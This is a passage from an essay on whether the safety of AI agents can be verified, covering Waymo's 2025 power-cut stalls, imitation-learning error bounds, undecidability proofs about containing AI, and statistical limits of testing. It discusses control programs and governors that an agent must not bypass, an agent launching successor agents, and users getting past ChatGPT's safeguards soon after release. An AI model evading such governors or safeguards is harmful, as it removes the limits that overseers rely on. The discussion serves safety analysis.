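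Researchers have improved replay, but it still can't fully respond to what the system does. *LaWanle* (2026) explains that on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, scoring a model by its distance from the human's path rewards it for continuing the car's current motion. A newer benchmark, NAVSIM, simulates the consequences of each plan, and its second version adds views rendered in advance near the human's path. Even there, a model "never sees a view that its own plan produced". *DriveE2E* (2025) generates the view from wherever the system has driven, but the other road users still follow their recorded paths, so a lorry won't brake for a car that wasn't in the original recording.

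Closed-loop tests can reveal differences that replay misses. *WorkIng* (2026) ran two driving systems through simulated highway work zones and found almost equal overall scores. One system made more progress by driving aggressively, while the other committed fewer infractions. Replay could not have shown this trade-off, because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

Replay is still useful for comparing versions of the same system. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites a result from the robotaxi company Waymo that open-loop error and closed-loop failure rates followed a regular relationship as models of one design received more data and computing power. The relationship did not hold between designs.

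Testers can also give more weight to recorded histories that the new policy makes more likely. The environment's terms in the product above cancel out, so testers don't need to know them. But this doesn't help with an action that nobody took in the recordings. If the purchasing agent would have written to a supplier that the human buyers never contacted, the company's records contain no reply to test it on.

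### One error in ten thousand steps

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much worse a system that learns by copying an expert can perform when its actions affect what it meets next. Suppose that, in the situations the expert encounters, the system's action differs from the expert's with an average probability of e per step. On a fixed stream of T such cases, it makes Te errors on average. With e = 0.0001 and T = 100, that is 0.01, or an average of one error per hundred runs.

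If the copy acts for itself and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, its expected extra cost is at most T²e. With the same numbers, this bound is 100² × 0.0001 = 1, a hundred times as large.

The difference arises after the first error, when the copy may be in a situation the expert never got into. The measured error rate doesn't cover such situations, and in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong. If the chance of a first error is 0.0001 at each step, the expected number of wrong steps is then about 0.0001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1), or roughly 0.5. It reaches the full bound of 1 if all the risk falls on the first step. An average of 0.0001 over 100 steps allows a 1% chance of an error at step one and no chance later. If that error makes all 100 steps go wrong, the expected number of wrong steps is 1% of 100, or 1.

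Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, confirm that the bound is tight, meaning some problems reach quadratic growth. They also cite an example in which a program predicts the next item in a sequence. Testers measure its error rate while giving it the correct previous item, but in use it must rely on its own previous answer. Their formula gives about 0.50 expected errors for the numbers above.

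The bound assumes very little, so it is a worst-case limit and a poor forecast of what will usually happen. A car that drifts ten centimetres from the middle of its lane, for example, can usually steer back. But on long tasks the bound can guarantee nothing. The total cost can't exceed T, and with e = 0.0001 the bound reaches T at 10,000 steps. At that length, it doesn't rule out failure at every step, even for an agent that agreed with the expert 99.99% of the time in testing.

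Ross, Gordon and Bagnell improve on this with DAgger (dataset aggregation). They let the copy act, ask the expert what to do in each situation it reaches, add the answers to the training data, retrain the copy and repeat. If the copy reaches an error rate of e on its own situations, and one wrong action adds at most u to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most uTe. With u = 5, the bound in the example falls from 1 to 0.05.

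If a single error can ruin the whole task, u is about as large as T and the improvement disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even one that can query the expert during learning.

DAgger answers part of premise 4, because nobody has to list the agent's situations in advance if the agent's own runs produce them. But it needs a place where the agent can make errors safely and an expert who knows what to do next. The racing game in which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested it offered both. A company could let its purchasing agent practise on orders the company can cancel, but a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. Spending limits and delays before payment make u smaller, which helps even if e stays the same.

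### When feedback settles down

The main reply to premise 3 is that people can sometimes model feedback, and that the changes it causes sometimes stop. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that affect the outcomes they are about. A bank that predicts an applicant is likely to default on a loan may therefore charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the paper, D(θ) is the population that results from using a model with settings θ. The model is *performatively stable* if no other settings would do better on D(θ). If the bank retrained a stable model on data from D(θ), it would get the same model.

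To put numbers into one of their examples, suppose the bank first predicts a 50% chance of default for everyone, and 70% of a risky group then default. Suppose also that each percentage point added to the group's predicted risk raises its default rate by a quarter of a point. When the bank retrains its model to predict 70%, which is 20 points higher, 75% default, and when it retrains again to predict 75%, 76.25% default. After a few more rounds, the prediction and the default rate settle at about 76.7%.

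Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

*ε < γ / β*

ε measures how far the population shifts for a given change in the model. The other two quantities describe the *loss*, the penalty for wrong predictions. γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β is an upper bound on how fast its slope changes when the model or the data change. Under these conditions, each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. In the bank example, each round shrinks the gap to a quarter of its previous size.

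If the world reacts weakly and smoothly enough to an agent's actions, a tester can wait for the reaction to settle and then measure a meaningful error rate. This is a real answer to the claim that feedback makes an agent's future inputs unknowable, and it may be sufficient for many systems that make one kind of prediction about a large population.

The convergence theorem does not extend easily to a general agent. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their conditions is missing. One of their examples has no stable point, because the outcome is 1 when the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. A traffic forecast could behave like this if drivers fill the roads it predicts will be clear and avoid those it predicts will be jammed. The theorem also requires the loss to be strongly convex in the model's parameters, which is generally not true for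 neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) tries to avoid this requirement by making the population depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters.

Another condition is that deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same population. Fraudsters who gradually learn what a purchasing agent checks would violate this condition. Retraining also relies on evidence from deploying one model after another, whereas step 5 of the argument concerns what anyone can know before deploying an agent.

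A stable model may not be a good one, either. In the bank example, the model with the smallest average squared error predicts that 90% of the risky group will default, and 80% do. It exaggerates the risk but scores better than the stable model because its predictions make people's outcomes more certain. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictors can shape outcomes while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the truth. An accurate record therefore doesn't show that a system's influence has been harmless.

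### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. When a car can't determine whether to go, it may request confirmation from a remote worker, and it waits until someone answers.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the state regulator. Some lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and replies slowed down. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. Nine minutes earlier, the mayor had texted the company's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine, according to messages reported in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel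 Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, and the car drove itself away from over 96% of them. Waymo says not all the stops involved dark traffic lights, since some cars were stuck in traffic. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which seems to confuse stops with cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times, and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

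Testing one car at one dark traffic light would probably not have revealed the problem, because the car would have asked for help and somebody would have replied promptly. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

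As a made-up example, suppose the remote staff can answer 60 requests a minute. If 50 arrive each minute, few cars wait long. If 70 arrive, the queue grows by ten every minute, so after half an hour a new request has 300 ahead of it and takes about five minutes to reach the front, even though no individual car has changed. Waymo later said, in February 2026, that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, but the number may have been different on the day of the power cut.

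Waymo's account suggests that requests led to delays, which led to congestion. It is less clear how much the congestion then caused further requests, completing the loop. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. He speculated that a poor system for managing the queue could have made the delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would explain.

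Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". This fits the case for closed-loop testing quite well, because the fleet, the remote staff and the streets together produced the delays. A test of the driving software alone would have missed most of what mattered.

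The case is weaker evidence for premise 4. Bryant Walker Smith calls the conditions unusual but foreseeable, and Waymo's engineers found a way to deal with them within weeks. The company now gets an alert when requests suddenly increase, and it can mark a region as blacked out. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), cars that have this information don't need to contact remote staff at dark traffic lights. This should weaken the loop, but it also removes a check Waymo had added for safety.

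Another loop appeared the following summer. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. The stranded cars prolonged the jam that had drained their batteries, a problem that the fix for dark traffic lights did not address.

### Many copies of one agent

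Waymo's fleet also shows why many copies of one system can be riskier than the same number of unrelated systems. If each of 800 cars independently has a 1% chance of needing help in any given minute, about eight will need it at once on average, and a team that can handle 20 will almost never fall behind. But if a power cut makes a tenth of the cars request help at once, the team will face 80 requests. A single car's average rate of requests over a normal year would give hardly any warning of this.

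Human drivers also react to a blackout all at once, but they differ in caution and experience, and they don't all wait for the same small group of people. Copies of one system share their habits and often their support staff. Each copy is also part of the others' environment, so testing one copy alone samples histories from the wrong distribution.

The number of copies of a model can also change whether feedback settles down. If one small bank uses a harsh credit model, rejected borrowers can go elsewhere and default rates hardly change. If every bank uses that model, the same predictions may have a much larger effect, which means a larger ε in the condition above. An unchanged model could therefore meet the condition in a pilot scheme but fail it in full deployment.

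The robotaxi fleet is a narrow system, so it is only indirect evidence about general agents, but the mechanism doesn't depend on driving. If a thousand companies used the same purchasing agent during a port strike, all the copies might pick the same alternative supplier. Each order would look sensible by itself, but together they could exhaust the supplier's stock and raise its prices, leaving the copies to respond to a shortage they had created.

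Waymo's engineers could at least identify the streets, chargers and remote staff that their cars shared. The makers of a general agent would have to do the same for every supplier, website and bank that its copies might use. They could release it gradually and watch for trouble at each stage, as many software companies do. That would probably catch some loops early, but others might appear only at a larger scale, since Waymo's confirmation requests had also worked well at a smaller one.

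## Can safety be proved for every situation at once?

Feedback and large fleets would not matter if someone had shown that the agent acts safely in every possible history. Nobody can show this by trying each history, but a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases without listing them. This is a serious objection to the argument, because a proof may not need the description that, according to premise 4, nobody can write.

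### A proof that covers every list

The specification of a sorting program is that its output contains exactly the numbers in the input, in ascending order. One such program starts with an empty list and takes the input numbers one at a time. It puts each new number just before the first larger number in its list, or at the end if none is larger.

We can prove the program right for all of its infinitely many possible inputs by *induction*, which means showing that a statement is true at the start and that every step keeps it true. Here the statement is that the list is in order and contains exactly the numbers taken so far. This is true at the start, when the list is empty and the program has taken no numbers. Suppose it is true after k numbers, and the program takes another number, x. Every number in front of x's new place is no larger than x, because the program stopped at the first larger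 one. Every number behind x is larger, because the list was already in order. So the list is still in order, now with k + 1 numbers, and the program has lost none of them. The statement is therefore true after any number of steps.

The proof covers lists of a billion numbers and lists that nobody will ever write down. Computer scientists use the word *invariant* for a statement that every step preserves. An invariant stays true however long the program runs, so the method also works for programs that never stop, which may include an agent. But the prover has to be able to read the program, which a tester watching from outside can't do.

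### The seL4 kernel and what its proof assumes

People have done the same for important software. A *kernel* is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the computer. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report a proof that a small general-purpose kernel always follows its specification. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C code, while Parnas had seen proofs only for programs of well under 500 lines. Yampolskiy quotes Gerwin Klein, the lead author, on the limits of verification.

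The team described the kernel at three levels: an abstract specification of what each request from a user's program does, a more detailed specification that adds the data structures, and the C code itself. They then proved that each level does only what the level above allows, using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. About 80% of what they had to show was that the code preserves invariants, which are properties that must stay true as the kernel runs. For example, the kernel may keep a list of tasks waiting to run, with each task linked to its neighbours. The team had to show that every part of the kernel keeps those links correct, even parts unrelated to the list. The proof let them predict "precisely how the kernel will behave in every possible situation".

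That claim holds only under some assumptions. In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of low-level assembly code were correct. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the current assumptions. The project no longer has to trust the compiler on some types of processor, because automatic tools check its output. It still assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. It also assumes the hardware behaves as modelled and no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory. The proof that secrets don't leak ignores timing, so an attacker might still learn something from how long an operation takes. If a cosmic ray changes a bit of memory, the predictions no longer hold, and *What the Proofs Assume* concludes that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world".

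These assumptions are modest, and engineers can inspect most of what they cover. The list is short partly because the kernel makes so few decisions. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) points out that complex parts such as memory management lie outside the verified kernel. More precisely, Klein and colleagues explain that the kernel enforces decisions about who gets which memory, while other programs make those decisions. The team therefore had to prove that the mechanism works, but not that the policies for using it are sensible. For the purchasing agent, the company mostly wants to check the policy.

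### Good histories and Rice's theorem

Several authors argue that computability theory rules out this kind of proof for a general AI. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, also works with histories. Let H be the set of all possible histories and G the set of good ones. Jilk makes no attempt to say which belong in G. He requires only that some histories are good and some are not, that the empty history is good, and that after any good history the agent has an action that keeps the history good whatever input comes next. (His printed condition lets the choice of action depend on the input that follows it, but his proof needs the stronger version given here.)

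If x is the sequence of inputs so far and y the sequence of actions, Jilk counts a policy P as good when

*for every history (x, y) in G and every next input x′, the history (xx′, yP(x, y)) is also in G.*

Verifying an agent means deciding whether its policy ever turns a good history into a bad one.

Jilk now applies a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Take any property of what programs compute, as opposed to how someone wrote their code. If some programs have the property and others lack it, then the property is undecidable, so no algorithm gives the right answer for every program. A policy that always picks a good action has Jilk's property, and a policy that picks one bad action after a good history lacks it. So no algorithm can decide, for every agent, whether it always behaves well. (This needs at least one good policy that a computer can carry out, which exists for any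 rule an agent can obey by doing nothing.)

The result is correct, but it has little to do with general intelligence. It also applies to sorting. Some programs put their input in ascending order and others don't, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts correctly. Yet a one-paragraph proof was enough to show that the program above does. Rice's theorem rules out a single checker that works for all programs, but it doesn't settle what people can prove about a program they designed with the proof in mind.

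Jilk accepts that his result does not rule out proof by hand, and gives the easy example of an agent that never acts. He is concerned about the amount of work, since the developers would need a new proof each time they changed the code. For an agent that learns, the proof would have to account for how the agent changes in response to every possible sequence of inputs. Both points are fair, but they are about how much work a proof would take, and the theorem does not strengthen them.

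### When only the situation varies

The halting problem asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can answer this in every case. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the algorithm to itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts. Alfonseca and colleagues use this result to show that nobody can write a function Harm(R, D) that decides, for every program R and state of the world D, whether running R on D will harm people. Their proof has five steps:

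1. Suppose Harm(R, D) always gives the right answer.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm. It takes another program T and an input I, runs T on I in isolation, and does something harmful if that run ever stops.
3. HaltHarm then harms people exactly when T stops on I.
4. So Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) would tell us whether T stops on I, for any T and I.
5. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, so Harm can't exist.

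After the press reported the paper as showing that safe AI is impossible, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which argues that engineers need to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable.

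This answers Jilk's theorem, in which the programs vary, but only partly answers Alfonseca and colleagues. In their proof, the program R is always HaltHarm and only the input D changes, so the premise that an agent takes the world as its input matters here. If a single agent will run whatever program it comes across, the situations it can meet include every possible program, and no algorithm can sort all those situations into harmful and harmless ones.

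CSER's second reply for this case is that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out the steps of any program, but people choose what to work out, and they choose it for reasons. I find nothing in the mathematics against this reply, though it depends on a design decision that many developers don't make. Assistants that write code usually run it too, and may download more code. Their developers would have to restrict which programs the assistants run, or for how long.

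Even for HaltHarm, a certifier can easily answer whether the program is safe in every situation. It is not, because any T that stops at once makes it harmful. But nobody can sort the situations one by one without ever making a mistake. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if a control program blocks it when it would do harm and allows it otherwise. A designer who drops the second requirement can build a control program that blocks everything it has not shown to be harmless. It will block some harmless runs, but it will never allow a harmful one. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a perfectly cautious control program, but it limits how useful one can be.

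### Machines that always stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building AI systems that are guaranteed to stop. They assume a "judge", a function that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations, so it always stops. If its inputs are L bits long, someone could in principle run it on all 2^L inputs and apply the judge to each input and its output.

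The guarantee no longer holds when developers put the network in a loop, as they do to make an agent, because the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest a reward that falls over time, so that continuing eventually lowers the reward by more than any result could add. The counter is the better idea, since the falling reward works only if the system pursues the reward.

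Safety can be undecidable even for programs that always stop, although Melo and colleagues sometimes write as if stopping were enough. For any program T, we can write a second program that accepts a number n, runs T for n steps, and gives a harmful output only if T has stopped by then. This second program always stops, but it is safe for every n only if T never stops, so no algorithm can decide the safety of all such programs. A fixed limit on steps solves this because a program that runs for at most a million steps, for example, can read at most a million symbols, which leaves a finite number of inputs to check.

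A shorter reply to all the undecidability results, based on the same reasoning, is that every real computer has finite memory and therefore finitely many states, so an exhaustive search would eventually settle any question about it. This is true but of little practical help, because even a 64-bit adder has 2^128 possible inputs, far too many to try. Melo and colleagues add that checking one computer this way takes a much larger computer, which would then need checking too. They want designers to keep the number of cases closer to 2^80, and they acknowledge that a system whose alignment is decidable may still be misaligned.

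In an unrefereed preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that restricting AI to finite machines doesn't help, because nobody can certify safety across all possible finite hardware. The argument relies on a theorem about finite structures that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as a table that records what every memory cell of a computer contains at every moment of a run. For any program M, there is a logical sentence that is true in some finite structure exactly when M eventually stops. An algorithm that could decide which sentences are true in *all* finite structures would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

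That conclusion has little bearing on one fixed system. A company that wants to certify its purchasing agent on its own servers is dealing with one finite structure, and Gumbau Mezquita concedes that an exhaustive search can settle such a case. "All finite hardware" has no upper limit on size, so in this respect it is more like an infinite domain than like any machine. He also shows that checking a single finite system can take an impractical amount of computation, but only for the worst specifications. Chess is his example of a finite problem too big to search, but proving that a chess program never makes an illegal move requires no search.

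Gumbau Mezquita answers that a general AI would rewrite itself, so a certificate would have to cover whatever it becomes next. He proves that for certain kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can tell for every program whether its next change will alter its safety status. As he says, this is another application of Rice's theorem, so it does not rule out a proof about a particular program. Suppose the purchasing agent rewrites its negotiating tactics each night but cannot alter a separate program that refuses payments above €10,000. The proof about the payment limit remains valid after every rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply when designers restrict the permitted changes, but replies that the system then loses some of its ability to improve itself. He goes too far in concluding that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have lasting certification.

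He also argues that a verifier with finite time can examine only some of a system's behaviour, so a system could behave well there and badly everywhere else. This is a real problem for testers but not for someone who reasons from the code, since the proof about the sorting program didn't involve running it. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* similarly uses results from Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will display undecidable behaviour. That doesn't rule out proofs about particular properties of particular systems either.

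### The model of the world

Another of Jilk's arguments doesn't depend on computability and is harder to answer. Even if the developers prove that an agent always stays within G, somebody still has to choose G so that the histories in it have good consequences. A history contains only the agent's inputs and outputs, such as camera images and commands to a motor. To decide which commands are acceptable after which images, the developers must know what the commands will do to the people nearby.

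Jilk thinks proving safety for every situation would take a complete model of the world. Physics can't supply one, partly because small differences in the starting conditions can grow until prediction fails. An agent that deals with people would also need models of psychology and society, which are much less successful than those in physics. He considers the rule "never kill a human". If the developers list the ways of killing someone, the list will be incomplete. If they write "do not cause a human's death" instead, they have to define "cause" and decide how much risk counts and who is responsible when several people contributed.

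This is the gap between model and world that Smith described in 1985, and it is why premise 4 makes safety hard to prove. Even if an agent is simple, finite and guaranteed to stop, its developers may be unable to predict what its actions will lead to. A solution to the halting problem, for example, would not help the purchasing agent's developers know which suppliers a port strike will affect.

How much of the world a proof must describe depends on what the developers want to prove, so the description doesn't always have to be complete. To prove that the agent never spends more than its budget, for example, they don't need to know anything about suppliers. They can assume that suppliers might do anything and show that the spending limit still holds.

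### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most ambitious research programme in this area, which makes use of that point. It describes a family of approaches that combine a world model, a specification of acceptable effects, and a *verifier*. The verifier produces an auditable proof or other guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The paper's 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Sanjit Seshia. Yampolskiy uses Seshia's warning about modelling the environment to support premise 4.

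The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than a proof of perfect safety, and the developers can use several world models or weight them by how likely each is to be right. A model should cover all future effects that are relevant to the specification, but it can leave out the rest. If feasible, it should *over-approximate* the relevant effects, which means allowing for everything that could happen and possibly more. A system that is safe under all those possibilities is also safe in the real world.

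Dalrymple and colleagues think testing can't provide this level of confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports theory over trial and error, but bridges have the continuity that Parnas found missing in software, and they don't have to respond to what people say to them.

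Suppose, for example, that the purchasing agent's specification is never to pay out more than €10,000 a day. The world model can allow suppliers, fraudsters and courts to send any message at any time. It needs only a few assumptions, such as that the bank carries out each payment order no more than once. The proof is then fairly easy, and nobody has to foresee the messages.

Now suppose the specification is that the factory never stops for lack of a part. If the model puts no limits on what suppliers do, all of them could fail to deliver at once, and no agent can meet the specification. So the developers have to assume more, perhaps that at most two of the five suppliers will fail at the same time. They could then prove that the agent always places a full order with each of three suppliers. The proof is correct, but a port strike that stops all five will still stop the factory. The assumptions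 that make a useful specification provable may rule out events that actually happen.

Probabilities don't remove the difficulty. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of serious harm is at most one in a million a year if the model is right, and the engineers see a 1% chance that it leaves out something important. All they can then conclude is that

*P(harm) ≤ P(harm | model is right) + P(model is wrong) = 0.000001 + 0.01*

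which is about 1%. A better proof hardly changes this total. Using several models helps if at least one of them contains what the others omit, but people who share a blind spot may write all of them.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that developers should assume distribution shift will occur, because powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations. This is a good argument against testing, which is how they use it, but it also applies to any world model that people write before those situations exist. The best reply is that a model makes its assumptions explicit, so engineers can examine each one and watch for signs that it has failed. The seL4 project defends its list of assumptions similarly. But that list is mostly about a processor and its memory. A list for an agent that works among people would be much longer, with no obvious way to tell when it was complete.

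Later work has not closed this gap. Melo and colleagues support building AI from parts with proven properties, but they take the judge function as given and report no experiments. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a version in which the AI must attach a proof of safety to each action. A simple program can check such proofs quickly, but the AI then can't take any safe action whose proof is too long or too hard to find. Neither work offers a way to establish that a world model is good enough.

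### Limits on what an agent can do

Developers can avoid most of the world model by proving something about the agent's outputs alone. Jilk describes a "deontological governor", a separate program that receives the history so far and the agent's next proposed action. It is named after the branch of ethics that judges actions by rules. If the proposed action obeys the rules, it goes ahead; otherwise, the governor substitutes one that does.

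The proof that this works is an induction like the one for the sorting program. The empty history obeys the rules. If the history so far obeys them, the governor allows only actions that keep it that way. So every history obeys the rules, whatever the agent proposes and whatever inputs it receives. The developers don't have to understand the agent, which may be a neural network that nobody can interpret, and they don't need a new proof when it learns something. Premise 4 is no obstacle for rules of this kind, because the developers can describe the input space as "anything at all".

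The induction requires that an algorithm can decide whether an action obeys the rules, that the agent cannot alter or bypass the governor, and that a permitted substitute always exists. For payments the substitute is easy, because the governor can refuse to pay. For a car the obvious substitute is to stop, but an action that satisfies the rules can still be the wrong thing to do. Waymo's cars, for example, added to the congestion in San Francisco by waiting at junctions where the traffic lights were out.

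Melo and colleagues propose the same arrangement, with the judge replacing any output it rejects. They compare it to Constitutional Classifiers, trained filters that block harmful text from language models. These filters are useful but don't come with the same guarantee. A programmer can prove that a filter rejects every payment above €10,000, because the amount is in the payment order, but nobody has a definition of harmful text precise enough to prove that a trained filter catches all of it.

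Rice's theorem becomes a practical problem when one of the agent's permitted actions is to write and launch another agent. The governor then has to decide whether an arbitrary program will always obey the rules, and no algorithm can do that in every case. Jilk suggests requiring every successor to use the same governor. This would restrict successors to the same kinds of inputs and outputs, and he is not sure that an algorithm can always recognise whether an agent has installed the governor properly.

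The larger problem is that these rules leave out so much. A limit of €10,000 per payment doesn't stop the agent from making fifty payments of €9,000, so the developers need a daily limit as well. A daily limit doesn't stop the agent from emailing an employee to ask for a payment from another account. The developers could forbid payments to anyone who isn't on an approved list, and prove that the agent obeys, but the proof would not show that the people on the list are honest. Each rule covers a harm that somebody has thought of and can recognise from the output alone.

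Such limits are still worth having, because they cap the damage. With a limit of €10,000 a day, the agent can't pay out more than €2.5 million in 250 working days, however strange the messages it receives. The proof doesn't show how much of that the agent will waste, so the company has to find out by watching what the agent buys.

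## How much can a finite sample of tests show?

A company that watches what its purchasing agent buys is collecting a sample. Pollsters estimate how millions of people will vote by asking about a thousand of them, without knowing why each person votes as they do. An engineer could use the same method to estimate how often an agent will fail. If the test cases are drawn at random from the situations the agent will meet, the failure rate in testing is an estimate of the failure rate in use. The engineer doesn't have to describe those situations first, so premise 4 no longer seems to matter.

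### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose the agent fails on each case with the same probability p, and the result of one case has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n cases and no failures can ask how high p could be before such a clean record would be surprising. With the usual threshold of 5%, the limit is the value of p for which

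*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

*p ≈ 3/n*

If the agent handles 3,000 orders without a failure, its failure rate is below about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would have no failures. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular agent's rate is below the limit, because that chance also depends on how reliable such agents usually are.

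The formula doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, so 3,000 random tests without a failure are as informative about a language model with 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs as about the thermostat with 82. But establishing a very low failure rate takes many tests, because a limit ten times lower requires ten times as many.

In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long such testing would take for systems such as aircraft controls. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. The expected wait for a single failure is about 1.14 million years with one unit on test, or 114,000 years with ten. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this would take three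 times as long, with no failures during the test.

Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could save testing time by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from a program whose failure rate per input had fallen from 98% to under 0.1% over the first six bug fixes. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

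Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that most of them agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But nobody can confirm that the failures are independent at such low rates without testing for about as long as before. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The same doubt applies to using one language model to check another, since models trained on similar data probably make some of the same mistakes.

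AI developers can run many more tests than aircraft engineers, because agents are easy to copy. With a million copies, Butler and Finelli's 1.14 million years of testing would take just over one year. But somebody would have to judge the results, and Butler and Finelli point out that checking the answers often makes a test much slower than normal operation. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that anyone can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability.

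Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), written for the American research institute RAND, applied the same statistics to self-driving cars. Crashes involving human drivers in the United States kill 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to do this. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the company would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would take even longer to measure this precisely, because there would be fewer deaths to count.

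### When the tests differ from the work

Strigini (2025) explains in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the RAND calculation assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Changing a car's software or sending it to a new city breaks this assumption. Miles driven before the change then count as evidence only to the extent that someone can argue the change made no difference.

The cases must also be independent. Suppose a port strike happens about once in ten years, and the purchasing agent mishandles every order during a strike. If it processes 50,000 orders perfectly in a year without a strike, the 3/n rule puts its failure rate below 0.006%. But a strike affects all the orders at once, so those 50,000 orders amount to only one year of evidence about this kind of failure.

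Even when test cases are independent, the measured accuracy depends on the mix of cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* gives the example of an image classifier that is right about 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Two imaginary testers each try it on 1,000 pictures and count the results correctly. The tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, and the one who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. On pictures that matched Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the classifier would be right about 90.7% of the time.

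Mathematicians can put a limit on this kind of error using the *total variation distance* between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of situations. If the loss in each situation lies between 0 (no harm) and 1 (the worst harm), then

*|average loss in use − average loss in testing| ≤ total variation distance*

This is because we can turn the test mix into the real mix by moving probability from situations that are too common in the tests to those that are too rare. The distance is the amount of probability that has to move. In the worst case, all of it moves from situations with a loss of 0 to situations with a loss of 1, so the average loss rises by the whole distance.

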